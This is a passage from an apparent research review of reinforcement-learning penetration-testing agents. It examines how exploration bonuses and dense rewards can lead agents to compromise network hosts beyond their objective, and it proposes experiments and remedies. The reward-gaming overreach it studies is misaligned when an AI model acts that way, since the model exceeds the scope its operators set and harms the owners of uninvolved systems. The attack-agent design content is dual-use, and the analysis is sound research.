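Lowering the bonus weight also makes an unneeded compromise less worthwhile, but Forbes and colleagues caution that this can make the bonus less useful and generally doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In the example network, any fixed bonus below 1.99 is safe, but calculating that limit requires knowing the target's value, the action costs and the route, which would largely remove the need for an agent that explores.

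### What if the agent has to search?

The detour condition assumes the agent knows which host is the target. If the target is in a random place in each episode and the agent can recognise it only by compromising it, it can't avoid some unneeded compromises. An equal bonus for every host doesn't add to them, because the agent can't deliberately leave the target until last.

The bias returns as soon as the agent has evidence about which machine is the target. If a scan shows that one machine is almost certainly the target, the task reward favours attacking it first. With a per-episode bonus of 10, the agent does better to attack that machine last, so the bonus encourages it to misuse the scan result.

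The number of compromised hosts alone is not enough to tell whether a bonus is to blame. Meander, the scripted attacker in Bates and colleagues' experiments, explores every subnet and behaves much like an agent with a strong per-episode bonus, even though it doesn't learn from rewards.

Even when an agent has to search, novelty is a poor guide to useful information. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose alarm will ring once at an unknown time or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play, the display keeps showing digits and colours that follow a known random rule and reveal nothing about the alarm.

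Viteri and colleagues proved that if the agent maximises a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips the inspection. The same holds at any discount factor for two bonuses based on how unpredictable an observation is. The display keeps producing observations that earn a bonus, while the useful answer comes only once.

One server on a network might hold a list that identifies the target host, while ten office computers hold nothing of interest. A bonus that counts compromised hosts gives an agent ten times as much reward for compromising all ten office computers as for compromising the server.

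The proofs concern agents that maximise the bonus alone. If the agent also received a task reward, the list would be valuable because it leads to the target sooner. Viteri and colleagues also describe the best possible policies, not what an agent learns along the way. Their example shows that a search for novelty can differ from a search for the target, but not how often this happens in practice.

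### Why does curiosity work in video games?

Experiments with video games seem to contradict the idea that novelty distracts from the objective. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, and most of them scored better than random play. In *Breakout*, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Each hit earns points and makes the pattern of bricks more complicated, so the agent collects points by making the game less predictable. The agent also learned to stay alive, because running out of lives restores the full wall, which it has seen many times.

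An agent that avoids returning to a familiar starting state will play *Breakout* better, because an episode of the game ends in failure. In the example network an episode ends in success, so the same agent has a reason to put off taking the target host.

Other results from the same study show that curious agents don't always pursue the usual objective. When they controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator. Long rallies need skill, but neither side was trying to win the point. A simulated four-legged robot learned a movement that resembled walking, though nothing encouraged it to follow the track.

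Random play is also an easier standard to beat than an agent that learns from the score. Whitney and colleagues cite a study in which no bonus-based method did better across the Atari games as a whole than an agent that learned from the score and sometimes acted at random. Bonuses brought large gains in a few games with very sparse rewards, but those gains don't show that novelty and progress usually coincide.

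How far novelty and progress toward the target coincide depends on the network's layout. If eight hosts form a chain with the target at the end, each new compromise brings the agent closer to the target, and a bonus can't cause an unneeded compromise because every host is needed. The example network also has eight hosts, but six of them don't lead to the target. Novelty helps the agent move from one subnet to the next, but within a subnet it mostly leads to hosts the agent doesn't need.

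Henaff and colleagues tested a similar layout in a game with several corridors, most of them dead ends. In their simplified version, only one of M corridors leads to a reward, and the agent has time to cross just one per episode. The agent earns the same per-episode bonus in every corridor, so it has a 1 in M chance of settling on the right one. A lifelong bonus runs out in each corridor, so the agent moves on to the next. In the actual game, the average reward was 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the per-episode bonus.

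What the algorithm counts can matter as much as the layout. In the game with rooms and lava, Henaff and colleagues made the lifelong bonus count on-screen text messages, such as the one that appears when a door opens, instead of the agent's positions. The agent's average reward rose from 0.00 to 0.99, even with a new map in every episode. Opening a door is progress on any map, while a new position may be a dead end. On a network, entering a new subnet is more like opening a door, and compromising one more host in the same subnet is more like moving to a new position.

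## What happens when discovery is paid for in the task reward itself?

The learning algorithm adds the bonuses described so far, so a researcher can switch them off without changing the simulator. Some designs include a similar bonus in the task reward. The agent then earns points for finding, learning about or compromising a host, even if the host has nothing to do with the objective. These points also count towards the agent's score, so an agent that breaks into unneeded hosts can score higher than one that doesn't.

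### Rewarding information

Zhou, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *NIG-AP*, reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty about a network. For each host, the agent keeps probabilities for the operating system, the installed applications, the open ports and the protection mechanisms. The host's uncertainty, or *entropy*, is

H = −Σ p log p − Σ [q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)]

The first sum runs over the possible operating systems, where p is the probability of each. The second runs over everything that may or may not be present, such as a certain application, and q is the probability that it is. The reward for an action is the *information gain* minus a cost:

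r = H(before) − H(after) − cost

An action that reveals nothing has a gain of zero. Compromising a host sets its entropy to zero, so the gain equals all the remaining uncertainty about that host.

Suppose a host could be running any of four equally likely operating systems, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. It may also have two applications, two open ports and one protection mechanism, each with a probability of one half. These five features add 1 bit each, for a total of 7 bits.

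| Action | Entropy before | Entropy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the operating system | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Scan of the ports | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Successful exploit | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An exploit without scans would gain all 7 bits at once. If each action subtracts 1 point, the agent scores 6 points that way and 4 with the scans, although it may need the scans to choose an exploit that works.

The cost is supposed to depend on the severity and age of the vulnerability. The formula multiplies a severity score of up to 10 by an age score of 30 to 90, then applies a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. These products are so large that the result is practically 1, so nearly all exploits have the same cost.

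The paper also claims to prove that no action can have a negative gain. The proof assumes that every result makes the agent more confident in what it already believed, but a surprising result can make it less confident. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of one operating system and a scan rules it out, the other three may be equally likely, which raises the entropy from about 0.6 bits to 1.6. A compromise still can't have a negative gain, because it always reduces the entropy to zero.

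The formula does not include a host's value. If all eight hosts in the example network have 7 bits of uncertainty and each takes one exploit, the agent earns 12 points for compromising A and the target host, and 48 for compromising all eight. The gain is a difference between two states, much like a potential-based reward, but the agent keeps it when the episode ends.

This suits NIG-AP's stated aim of finding all the attack paths hidden in a network. But the paper also describes penetration testing as compromising target hosts within a limited time, and it uses the same reward for that. The reward doesn't fit the first aim perfectly either. Two routes to the same server are two attack paths, but the agent gains information about the server only the first time it breaks in, so within an episode it earns nothing more for reaching the server by the second route.

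Zhou and colleagues tested six versions of NIG-AP against two existing planners, using virtual machines arranged like a company network, with 1,798 possible actions. A planner that accounts for what it can't observe took 5.6 seconds to plan for one host and 27.4 seconds for two, and couldn't plan for three. Every version of NIG-AP took less than 0.35 seconds for up to four hosts.

Another test limited the planners to ten exploits and measured how often each planner chose the correct action. With 15 states, five versions of NIG-AP chose correctly in 43 to 57 per cent of them. FF, a classical planner that tries exploits in a fixed order, chose correctly in 10 per cent. The sixth version of NIG-AP used Q-learning, so it is the closest to the other agents discussed here. Its accuracy fell from 100 per cent with two states to 10 per cent with 15, the same as FF.

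NIG-AP also sent fewer packets than FF, about 190 per second compared with about 260. This suggests fewer wasted attempts, but none of these measures counts compromised hosts. The researchers also didn't test a version that was rewarded only for a target host, so the effect of rewarding information remains unknown.

### Payments in network simulators

CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator from Microsoft, rewards the agent for compromising ordinary machines as well as important ones. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of 100 points for a domain controller, the server that manages a company's user accounts, and 10 for a workstation. Breaking into a machine may also reveal a hidden part of the network. The simulator has no defender that adapts to the attack, so an extra compromise doesn't provoke a response.

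C-CyberBattleSim, a variant by Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment, lets the designer choose what to reward. According to its *Threat Models and Reward Function*, the options include one reward based on the number of machines the agent has discovered and another based on the number it owns. If the goal is control, the reward also favours obtaining credentials, such as passwords, and moving from machine to machine. The agent can lose points for hitting a firewall or attacking a machine it already owns, but no penalty is listed for compromising a machine that doesn't matter.

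Schwartz's first version of NASim gave no reward for discovery. The release notes for version 0.7 mention a reward for discovering a host, which the designer can leave at zero. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the StochNASim extension, in which the agent receives a fixed reward for each host that a scan reveals. The simulator generates a new network for every episode, so there are always new hosts to find.

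Rewarding discovery is less likely to cause unneeded compromises than rewarding the compromises themselves. In the example network, one scan from A would reveal all seven hosts behind it, and the agent would have nothing left to discover. But suppose one of the unneeded hosts led to a hidden subnet. To find the machines there, the agent would have to compromise that host and scan from it, which would delay reaching the target by two steps. By the same calculation as for a one-step detour, this is worthwhile if the scan earns more than about 4 points. Simon and colleagues give 1 point per host discovered, so a hidden subnet of five machines would be enough.

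Some simulators reward the agent repeatedly for the same machine. In *CyGym* (2025), the attacker's reward at each time step is a sum over all the devices it has compromised, so a device taken early can add to the reward at every later step. The attacker is also rewarded for probes that discover new devices, but these probes create a traffic pattern that the defender can use to detect the attack.

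### Payments that return in every episode

Each reset hides the hosts again and removes the agent's access, so the agent can earn the same points in the next episode. A task reward for discovery or compromise therefore works like a per-episode bonus. Training doesn't reduce this reward, and setting the bonus weight to zero doesn't change it.

The two differ in how they appear in the score. Suppose the example network pays 10 points for every host except the target, which is still worth 100:

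| | Direct route | Every host |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts compromised | 2 | 8 |
| Score if only the target pays | 98 | 92 |
| Score if every other host pays 10 | 108 | 162 |

If the discovery bonus is separate, the researcher can still measure performance on the task reward, where the six unneeded compromises lower the score by 6 points. If the bonus is part of the task reward, the same compromises raise the score by half, so a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring agent will keep the one that compromises the whole network.

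With a per-episode bonus, carrying the return over into the next episode made the direct route best again. This would not normally help here, because task returns stop at the end of the episode.

The fault in this case lies in the reward. Even a perfectly trained agent would compromise all eight hosts, because the designer rewards it for doing so.

### A route that uses every step

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *ShotFlex*, offer a rare look at the routes that such payments produce. ShotFlex uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible attacks and concentrates on the most rewarding ones. It earns the following for a successful exploit:

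r = host score × exploitability + bonus for entering a new subnet

The host score runs from 1 for a temporary machine to 9 for a database server, and the vulnerability's exploitability score goes up to 10. If the exploit fails, ShotFlex loses the product of the two scores. A route that doesn't reach the target host earns nothing.

Only the bonus for a new subnet rewards novelty. The rest rewards a host's importance and how easily it can be exploited, both of which are available to ShotFlex in advance. But the effect on unneeded hosts is similar, because every compromise along the route adds to the total reward.

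In the test network of ten hosts, the target had a host score of 3 and an exploitability of 7.5, for a reward of 22.5. The other three machines on the chosen route carried rewards of between 49 and 88.2 each. ShotFlex had to reach the target to earn anything, but most of its reward came from the machines it compromised on the way.

Yu and colleagues limited routes to 3, 4 and 7 hosts in networks of 5, 10 and 20 hosts, respectively, and each chosen route reached its limit. They attribute this to the reward, since using more of the available steps earns more, and they call the strategy aggressive.

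ShotFlex's route through the 20-host network crossed four subnets and compromised two machines in each of three subnets. Some of these machines may have been stepping stones, because firewalls can restrict which machines are reachable from the previous subnet. But at least one, a web server, was probably unneeded. The 20-host network extends the ten-host network, where the route reached the next subnet without compromising that server. ShotFlex included it in the larger network even though the paper gives its exploit only a 10 per cent chance of success.

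Yu and colleagues suggest penalising long routes more heavily to change this behaviour. The penalty in their experiments was 1 point per step, which is tiny compared with the value of another host. They didn't test ShotFlex with a reward for the target alone, which would have shown how many of the other machines it needed.

### When every host is a target

Rewarding the agent for every compromise makes sense if the network's owner wants a full audit. An owner who asks for all the weak points doesn't want the agent to stop at the first valuable server. Each machine is then a target host, so every compromise is needed.

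C-CyberBattleSim offers three goals. Under "control", the agent should take over as many machines as possible, and the episode ends when it has root access to every machine it can reach and control. Under "discovery", it should map the network and collect and send out all the data. Under "disruption", it should disable as much of the network as possible. A designer who chooses control or discovery is explicitly asking for broad coverage.

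The conflict arises when the reward covers more than the objective. A company might want to know only whether an outsider could reach its payroll server. If the simulator gives 100 points for that server and 10 for each workstation, the best policy also compromises every workstation that is easy enough to reach. The designer may have intended the 10 points only to encourage progress toward the server, but the agent cannot tell them apart from points for a goal.

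A sparse task reward avoids this conflict. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš and colleagues used a simulated company network that rewards the agent only for sending out the right data, not for discoveries. But the agent has to find a sparse reward before it can learn from it, which is the problem exploration bonuses are meant to solve.

### Dense and sparse rewards for defenders

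The closest controlled comparisons of the two kinds of reward come from network defence. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, trained defenders in Yawning Titan, a simulator in which an attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker acted on 90 per cent of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or, in some experiments, set up a decoy.

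The researchers compared a dense reward, which subtracted 1 point for each compromised machine, with two simpler ones. One gave 1 point whenever no machine was compromised, and the other subtracted 1 point only when every machine was. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and settings and tested every agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

Scores from different reward functions aren't comparable, so the researchers counted compromised machines directly. They counted after every action, because a defender can restore a machine before the end of the step and hide the fact that the attacker ever took it. The table shows the average number of compromised machines per step in the network of 50:

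| Who acts first | Decoys | +1 if none compromised | −1 if all compromised | −1 per compromised machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No | 0.90 | 19.72 | 7.68 |
| Attacker | Yes | 0.90 | 22.84 | 12.53 |
| Defender | No | 12.68 | 26.48 | 8.30 |
| Defender | Yes | 1.36 | 24.33 | 8.42 |

When the attacker acts first, the best possible result is 0.90. Agents trained with the positive reward reached it at every network size, while those trained with the dense reward reached it only with two machines.

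The dense reward performed best on the larger networks when the defender acted first and had no decoys. Because the attacker moved last, the network was free of compromised machines at the end of a step only if the attacker happened to do nothing, which it did on 10 per cent of steps. This made the positive reward too rare to learn from.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, extended the comparison by adding a reward that combined the two simple ones and a more detailed dense reward that also penalised defensive actions. They also randomised who acted first and ran tests in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the 13-machine company network from their earlier curiosity experiments. In MiniCAGE, the negative reward applied when the attacker disrupted the operational server, and the detailed dense reward was the one built into the simulator.

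The next table shows the average number of compromised machines per step, first over all episodes and then over the worst 5 per cent. The Yawning Titan figures include decoys and are averaged over all network sizes and orders of play.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, all | Yawning Titan, worst | MiniCAGE, all | MiniCAGE, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Negative only | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
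| Positive and negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Detailed dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The paper concludes that sparse rewards produce more effective defenders with less risk if the rewards match the goal and occur often enough in training. The Yawning Titan results strongly support this. In MiniCAGE, however, the average advantage was small, and the worst episodes were worse with the positive reward than with the simulator's dense reward.

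The defenders also differed in which attacks they prevented. In MiniCAGE, the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.03 times per episode against the defender trained with the dense reward, compared with 0.28 times against the one trained with the positive reward. But it gained privileged access to that server 8.1 times instead of 0.3, and to machines in the middle subnet 21.8 times instead of 1.3. The dense reward's largest penalty is for disruption, the only event that its defender prevented better. Against the defender trained with the positive reward, the attacker mostly stayed on user machines, which have the fewest privileges.

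Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards can lead defenders to use costly actions sparingly, even without a penalty for those actions. This was true in MiniCAGE, where defenders with a sparse reward restored fewer machines. In Yawning Titan, however, when the attacker acted first, defenders with the positive reward restored a machine on all 100 steps of an episode, while defenders penalized for each restoration did so on about 81.

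The training results also warrant caution. Performance fluctuated about 20 times as much over time with the dense reward as with the positive one, but this measure doesn't correct for reward size, and the dense reward can be up to 50 times as large. The two rewards tied on a measure of differences between training runs that does correct for size.

### From defenders to attackers

These experiments show that a dense reward can leave an agent with a worse policy even when it doesn't change which policy is best. When the attacker acts first in Yawning Titan, a defender that immediately restores the first machine every time gets the highest possible reward under both the positive and the simple dense scheme. In the 50-machine network with decoys, all 25 agents trained with the positive reward learned an optimal policy, but none of the 25 trained with the dense reward did, so the dense reward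 evidently made that policy harder to learn. Rewarding an agent for compromising unneeded hosts is a different problem, because it can make the direct route worse even for an agent that learns perfectly.

A defender also finds its positive reward much more easily than an attacker does. It begins with a clean or nearly clean network, so it can earn the reward from the start, while an attack agent begins far from its target. Once trained, the defenders that acted second in Yawning Titan earned the reward on all 100 steps. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their sparse rewards work partly because of the defender's starting position, and they don't claim that sparse rewards are always better.

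The negative reward failed because a defender incurs the penalty less often as it improves, which leaves it less to learn from. This problem doesn't apply to attackers either, because an attacker that improves reaches its target more often, so its reward becomes more frequent.

The dense rewards in these studies penalised compromised machines on every step, whether or not the situation was new, so they didn't reward novelty either. The attackers followed fixed scripts, so the experiments can't show how a reward for discovery would change an attacker's route.

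The evaluation method does carry over to attack agents. Bates and colleagues could compare the rewards fairly only because they counted compromised machines separately from the score. The equivalent for attack agents would be to count the hosts they compromise outside the objective, regardless of the reward for compromising them.

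## Has anyone shown that bonus-trained agents compromise hosts they do not need?

To show that a bonus causes unneeded compromises, a study has to count them in two otherwise identical agents, one trained with the bonus and one without. A limited search of preprints, as of October 2026, found no such comparison. It could have missed a study that appeared only in a journal, or one that gives its host counts in an appendix.

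The papers on NDSPI-DQN and CLAP, the best-documented attack agents with an exploration bonus, do not count the unneeded hosts their agents compromise. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* mentions another, a 2024 agent from Ren and colleagues that combines PPO with a memory and a curiosity module. The paper criticises earlier studies of this type for usually testing on a fixed network and comparing against few alternatives.

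The search also found no language-model attack agent trained with an exploration bonus. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the simpler agents rely on written prompts, while others also train on accounts of past penetration tests. The most recent type uses reinforcement learning with "verifiable environment rewards", which are task rewards that a program can check automatically, not rewards for novelty.

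Researchers have tried exploration bonuses on language models for other purposes. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for responses to which it assigned low probability. The paper warns that unlimited exploration can encourage poor answers or keep the policy from converging, so it caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) finds it unclear which exploration methods from deep reinforcement learning, if any, will work on modern language models.

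### A machine the agent should avoid

The 17-host network in *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network* includes a honeypot, which the agent is supposed to leave alone and which carries a 100-point penalty. The honeypot runs all five of the network's vulnerable services, while the other hosts run one or two. Zhou and colleagues say the honeypot is why their agents learned more slowly on this network than on the 80-host one, but the two networks also differed in other ways.

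Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner comparison in *GAIL-PT*. They trained a Q-learning agent with no exploration bonus on an eight-host NASim network, once with a honeypot and once with an ordinary machine in its place. The agent needed 5,000 episodes to find the best route with the honeypot and 4,000 without it. A honeypot can therefore slow learning even when nothing rewards the agent for novelty, so NDSPI-DQN's slower learning is not evidence that curiosity drew it into the honeypot.

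Chen and colleagues also recorded how often the agent broke into the honeypot. At the start of training, it did so in 100 per cent of episodes. A second agent, which earned extra reward for acting like successful earlier attacks, started at 0 per cent and stayed below the first throughout training. Researchers can therefore easily track compromises of a particular host. A study of bonuses also needs an agent without one for comparison, since an untrained agent can break into machines it doesn't need just by acting at random.

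An agent that learns to avoid a honeypot may still compromise ordinary machines it does not need. With NDSPI-DQN's discount factor of 0.9, a detour in the example network is worthwhile if the bonus exceeds about 11 points. A bonus of 20 would make every unneeded host worth taking, but it would be far too small to offset a 100-point penalty for compromising a honeypot.

### What the episode lengths show

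NDSPI-DQN's episode lengths are more informative. Early in training, episodes ran to the limit of 2,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues report that the agent then gradually learned to use as few steps as possible. An agent that broke into most of the network every time would need more steps, so this is evidence against the final policy compromising many unneeded hosts.

A few detours could still go unnoticed. Four of the network's Windows hosts are open to an exploit that succeeds about half the time and takes 1 point off the reward per attempt, so compromising one takes about two attempts on average. If none of the four is a stepping stone, compromising all of them would reduce the reward by about 8 points, while the two target hosts are worth 200. It would also add about eight steps, which would be hard to see on a graph that starts at 2,000.

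The episode lengths also do not show what the agent did during training. In an episode of 2,000 steps, it might have repeatedly attacked the same machine without success, or compromised every ordinary host on the network.

The algorithm gave the agent some reason to make detours, because it counted exploration bonuses only until the episode ended. NDSPI-DQN also chose actions partly at random, which could have caused some unneeded compromises even without the exploration bonus.

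### Fewer actions or more access?

CLAP's final experiment came closer to measuring unneeded compromises. Yang and Liu wanted to produce a variety of attackers, from those that go straight for the target to those that gain access to as much of the network as possible. They changed the CAGE simulator to give one reward for compromising the target, minus a small penalty per action, and another for each machine on which the agent escalated its privileges. They then measured how many actions each trained agent needed to compromise the target and how many accesses it gained.

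The simplest way to balance two rewards is to maximize their weighted sum, but this can miss good policies. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on the two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the second policy always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy.

CLAP instead uses what is called the Chebyshev metric, which compares each return V with the best value Z found so far for that objective:

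distance = max(w₁|V₁ − Z₁|, w₂|V₂ − Z₂|)

A smaller distance is better. If the best values are 10 and 10 and both weights are one half, the distance is 5 for each of the two extreme policies and 3 for the balanced one. By varying the weights, Yang and Liu obtained agents with different trade-offs between taking fewer actions and gaining more accesses. As a group, these agents did better than the ones they trained on weighted sums.

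This variety isn't evidence that RND, CLAP's exploration bonus, leads to unneeded compromises. The agents earned an explicit reward for every escalation, so they had a reason to spread through the network even without RND. The experiment also doesn't distinguish unneeded hosts from stepping stones.

However, Yang and Liu's experiment would be easy to adapt. They could set the weight of the access reward to zero and train CLAP with and without RND, keeping everything else the same. If the agent with RND gained more accesses on the way to the target, the bonus would be the likely cause.

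### Why the usual measures hide the effect

Success rates, rewards and episode lengths can't distinguish an unneeded compromise from a wasted action. In the example network, suppose one agent repeats a useless scan six times before it takes the target, while another compromises all six unneeded hosts first:

| | Direct route | Six useless scans | Six unneeded compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
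| Actions | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Task reward, undiscounted | 98 | 92 | 92 |
| Unneeded hosts compromised | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The last two agents also have the same discounted return, so only the number of compromised hosts tells them apart.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the share of networks an agent solves doesn't measure its efficiency, stealth or the quality of its route. In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) argue that studies should also report the number of actions, because a longer attack takes more time and is easier to detect.

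Their own results show that agents with the same success rate can take very different numbers of actions. In one scenario, they tested agents on 24 versions of a small network, where the shortest possible attack took nine actions. A Q-learning agent and two agents trained with another algorithm, A3C, all solved every version, but the Q-learning agent averaged 12.4 actions, while the A3C agents averaged 17.4 and 22.3.

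The number of actions can also be misleading. The A3C agent with the longer attacks earned slightly more reward, 304.4 points compared with 301.9. Both agents compromised every machine they could, so the difference must come from the points deducted for their actions. Each scan deducts 1 point and each exploit deducts 3, so the agent with the shorter attacks must have used about four more exploits or other 3-point actions on average. Becker and colleagues didn't use an exploration bonus, and every machine that could be compromised was a target, so their results provide no evidence about unneeded hosts.

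Small rewards for ordinary hosts make detours even harder to detect from the score. In the experiments in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, root access to an ordinary host earned 5 points. The agent needed an exploit and a privilege escalation, and each attempt at either deducted 3 points and succeeded nine times in ten. An unneeded compromise therefore lowered the score by only about 1.7 points on average, plus the deductions for any scans, while the two target hosts were worth 100 points each. The paper reports that inspecting the agents' behaviour by hand revealed clear differences beyond those in the numerical results.

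### A decisive experiment

A direct test would compare the same agent trained without a bonus, with a lifelong bonus and with a per-episode bonus. Both bonuses should measure novelty the same way, for example by hashing the agent's observations and counting how often each hash occurs, so that they differ only in whether the counts are reset after each episode. Neither bonus should count compromised hosts directly, because that would explicitly reward the behaviour under test.

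An experiment should test each bonus at several weights, set relative to the weight at which a detour becomes worthwhile. Half, twice and ten times that weight would be a reasonable range, because for an agent that knows the way to the target, detours should be worthwhile only at the larger two.

The networks should have 16, 26, 40 and perhaps 80 hosts, with two targets at every size so that larger networks have more unneeded hosts. At each size, the researchers should train some agents on a fixed network, where a trained agent doesn't need to search, and others on a new network in every episode. A network whose hosts all form a chain to the last target would provide a check, because it has no unneeded hosts and the correct count is therefore always zero.

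NASimJax is fast enough for this experiment, but its reward would need two adjustments:

- The researchers would have to remove the point it gives for each newly discovered host. Otherwise, even the agent without a bonus would have a reward for exploring.
- They would have to allow for the way NASimJax scales the task reward. With two target hosts worth 50 points each, it divides every reward by about 100. If the researchers didn't divide the bonus as well, it would be about 100 times too strong.

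The simulator should record every host the agent touches, compromises or gains root access to. It should also record which host first gave the agent access to each subnet, so that researchers can separate stepping stones from unneeded hosts. Some subnets in NASimJax can't be reached, and their hosts shouldn't count as ones the agent chose to leave alone.

The researchers should make these counts throughout training and again in a final test with the bonus and all learning switched off. For training, they should report both the average per episode and the total until the agent has learned the task, because a bonus can raise one and lower the other. Suppose an agent without a bonus compromises four unneeded hosts per episode and takes 1,000 episodes to learn, while an agent with a bonus compromises six but needs only 300 episodes. The bonus raises the average by half but reduces the total from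 4,000 to 1,800.

In the final test, all the agents should attack the same networks. The researchers should count successful and failed attacks separately, since an agent that gets stuck early may leave most hosts alone because it can't reach them. If an agent without a bonus solves only the easiest networks, the researchers should also compare the agents on only the networks they all solve.

Another agent should receive bonuses of the same size at random steps. Any extra reward can encourage longer episodes, so this agent would show how much of the effect is unrelated to novelty.

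Results vary between training runs, so researchers need to train each agent more than a few times. Suppose the average number of unneeded compromises per episode varies between runs with a standard deviation of one host. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one host at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 17 runs of each agent. With five runs of each, they could reliably detect only a difference of about two hosts.

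This experiment would take little computing time on small networks. It would need eight agents: one without a bonus, one with random bonuses, and six to cover two kinds of bonus at three weights each. With 17 runs per agent and 100 million steps per run, the experiment on 16-host networks would need 13.6 billion steps. That would take just under an hour at the top speed that Simon and colleagues report, 4 million steps per second, or about 26 hours at the pace of their own experiments, in which five such runs took 57 minutes. Neither figure includes the time needed to calculate the bonuses.

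### What would confirm or refute the claim?

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| A strong per-episode bonus adds unneeded compromises in the final test, and the number rises with the bonus weight | The bonus causes lasting detours |
| A lifelong bonus adds them during training, but not in the final test after long training | The bonus causes temporary detours |
| The agent touches more unneeded hosts but doesn't compromise more | The bonus encourages scanning or failed attacks, but not extra compromises |
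| Bonuses at random steps add just as many compromises | The extra reward causes the detours, not the novelty |
| Neither bonus adds a meaningful number of compromises, even at ten times the detour threshold | The claim is wrong for these agents and networks |

The most important test would be of the per-episode bonus on a fixed network. The calculations for the example network predict a large effect there, and a need to search can't explain any detours the agent makes. If a strong bonus had no effect even in agents that had learned the task well, the argument from reward design would have failed in the case where it should work best.

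A difference that isn't statistically significant would not refute the claim, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The researchers would need to decide in advance the smallest increase in compromises that would matter, such as half a host per episode. They could reject the claim only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely below that number.

On the largest networks, the agent without a bonus may never learn to reach the target, which would leave no trained policy for comparison. The researchers could then calculate the shortest route from the full description of the network and count how many more hosts the bonus-trained agent compromises than that route requires. This count wouldn't show that the bonus caused the extra compromises. To test that, they could first train both agents on examples of successful attacks, so that the one without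 a bonus also learns to reach the target.

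## Can the bonus be kept without the unneeded compromises?

A good remedy would still help the agent find the target but give it no reason to compromise other machines once it knows how to reach it. Designers can shrink the bonus, train the final policy without it, restrict what earns it, or help the agent find the target in some other way. Unneeded compromises can occur while the bonus is high, or persist because training stopped too early or the bonus never fades, and few remedies address all three cases.

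The figures for the example network below are again original calculations. Unless stated otherwise, the agent earns a per-episode bonus of 10 for each unneeded host, and the bonus return stops at the end of the episode. With these settings and no remedy, the best policy compromises all eight hosts.

### Reducing the bonus weight during training

The simplest remedy is a bonus weight that depends on the training step t:

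r = task reward + βₜ × bonus

The designer starts with a high weight on the bonus and lowers it on a schedule, which shrinks any bonus, including a per-episode one. A lifelong bonus also shrinks on its own, but only as events recur, so it can grow again on an unfamiliar network.

In the example network, detours stop being worthwhile once the bonus falls to 1.99, about a fifth of its original size.

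| Schedule | Episodes in which detours are worthwhile | Unneeded compromises by an agent that always chooses best |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weight | All | Six per episode |
| Straight line to zero over 1,000 episodes | 801 | 4,806 |
| 1 per cent less in each episode | 161 | 966 |

The faster schedule is better only if the agent finds the target and learns the route in time. If training stopped after 800 episodes under the slower schedule, the agent would still prefer to compromise everything.

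Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), who are not the group behind *GAIL-PT*, tested a linear schedule for the weight of an RND bonus on 61 Atari games in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. The schedule did better overall than a constant weight. In the games where RND beats an agent without a bonus, the average normalised score was 384 with the schedule and 427 with a constant weight, but both averages are too uncertain for the difference to mean much.

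The best schedule varies from task to task. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) compares decay rates on simulated walking and running, although its extra reward is for resembling an expert, not for novelty. A fast decay worked best where the expert was poor, and a slow one where it was fairly good. The researchers could choose sensible rates because they knew how good each expert was. The designer of an attack agent would need to know how long the agent will take to find its target, which is hard to predict. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that earlier work on bonuses doesn't settle how the balance should change during training, and uses an evolutionary search to find a schedule.

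A limited search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found no attack agent trained with a shrinking bonus weight. *Autonomous Penetration Testing Based on Improved Deep Q-Network* describes no schedule for reducing the curiosity bonus of the older agent NDSPI-DQN.

### Finishing on the task reward alone

A designer can also train the agent with the full bonus, then set the bonus weight to zero and continue training. This *fine-tuning* immediately removes the incentive for detours, but the agent still has to unlearn its preference for them.

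Suppose the agent in the example network has taken A and five of the unneeded hosts. It values compromising the sixth at about 107 and taking the target at 99. Without the bonus, the correct value of this detour is 97.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 97.01, so it falls below 99 after 16 attempts. The earlier detours take longer to unlearn because their estimates also include the bonuses for the later ones.

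This kind of error tends to correct itself. The agent keeps choosing the overvalued action, receives less than it expected and lowers its estimate.

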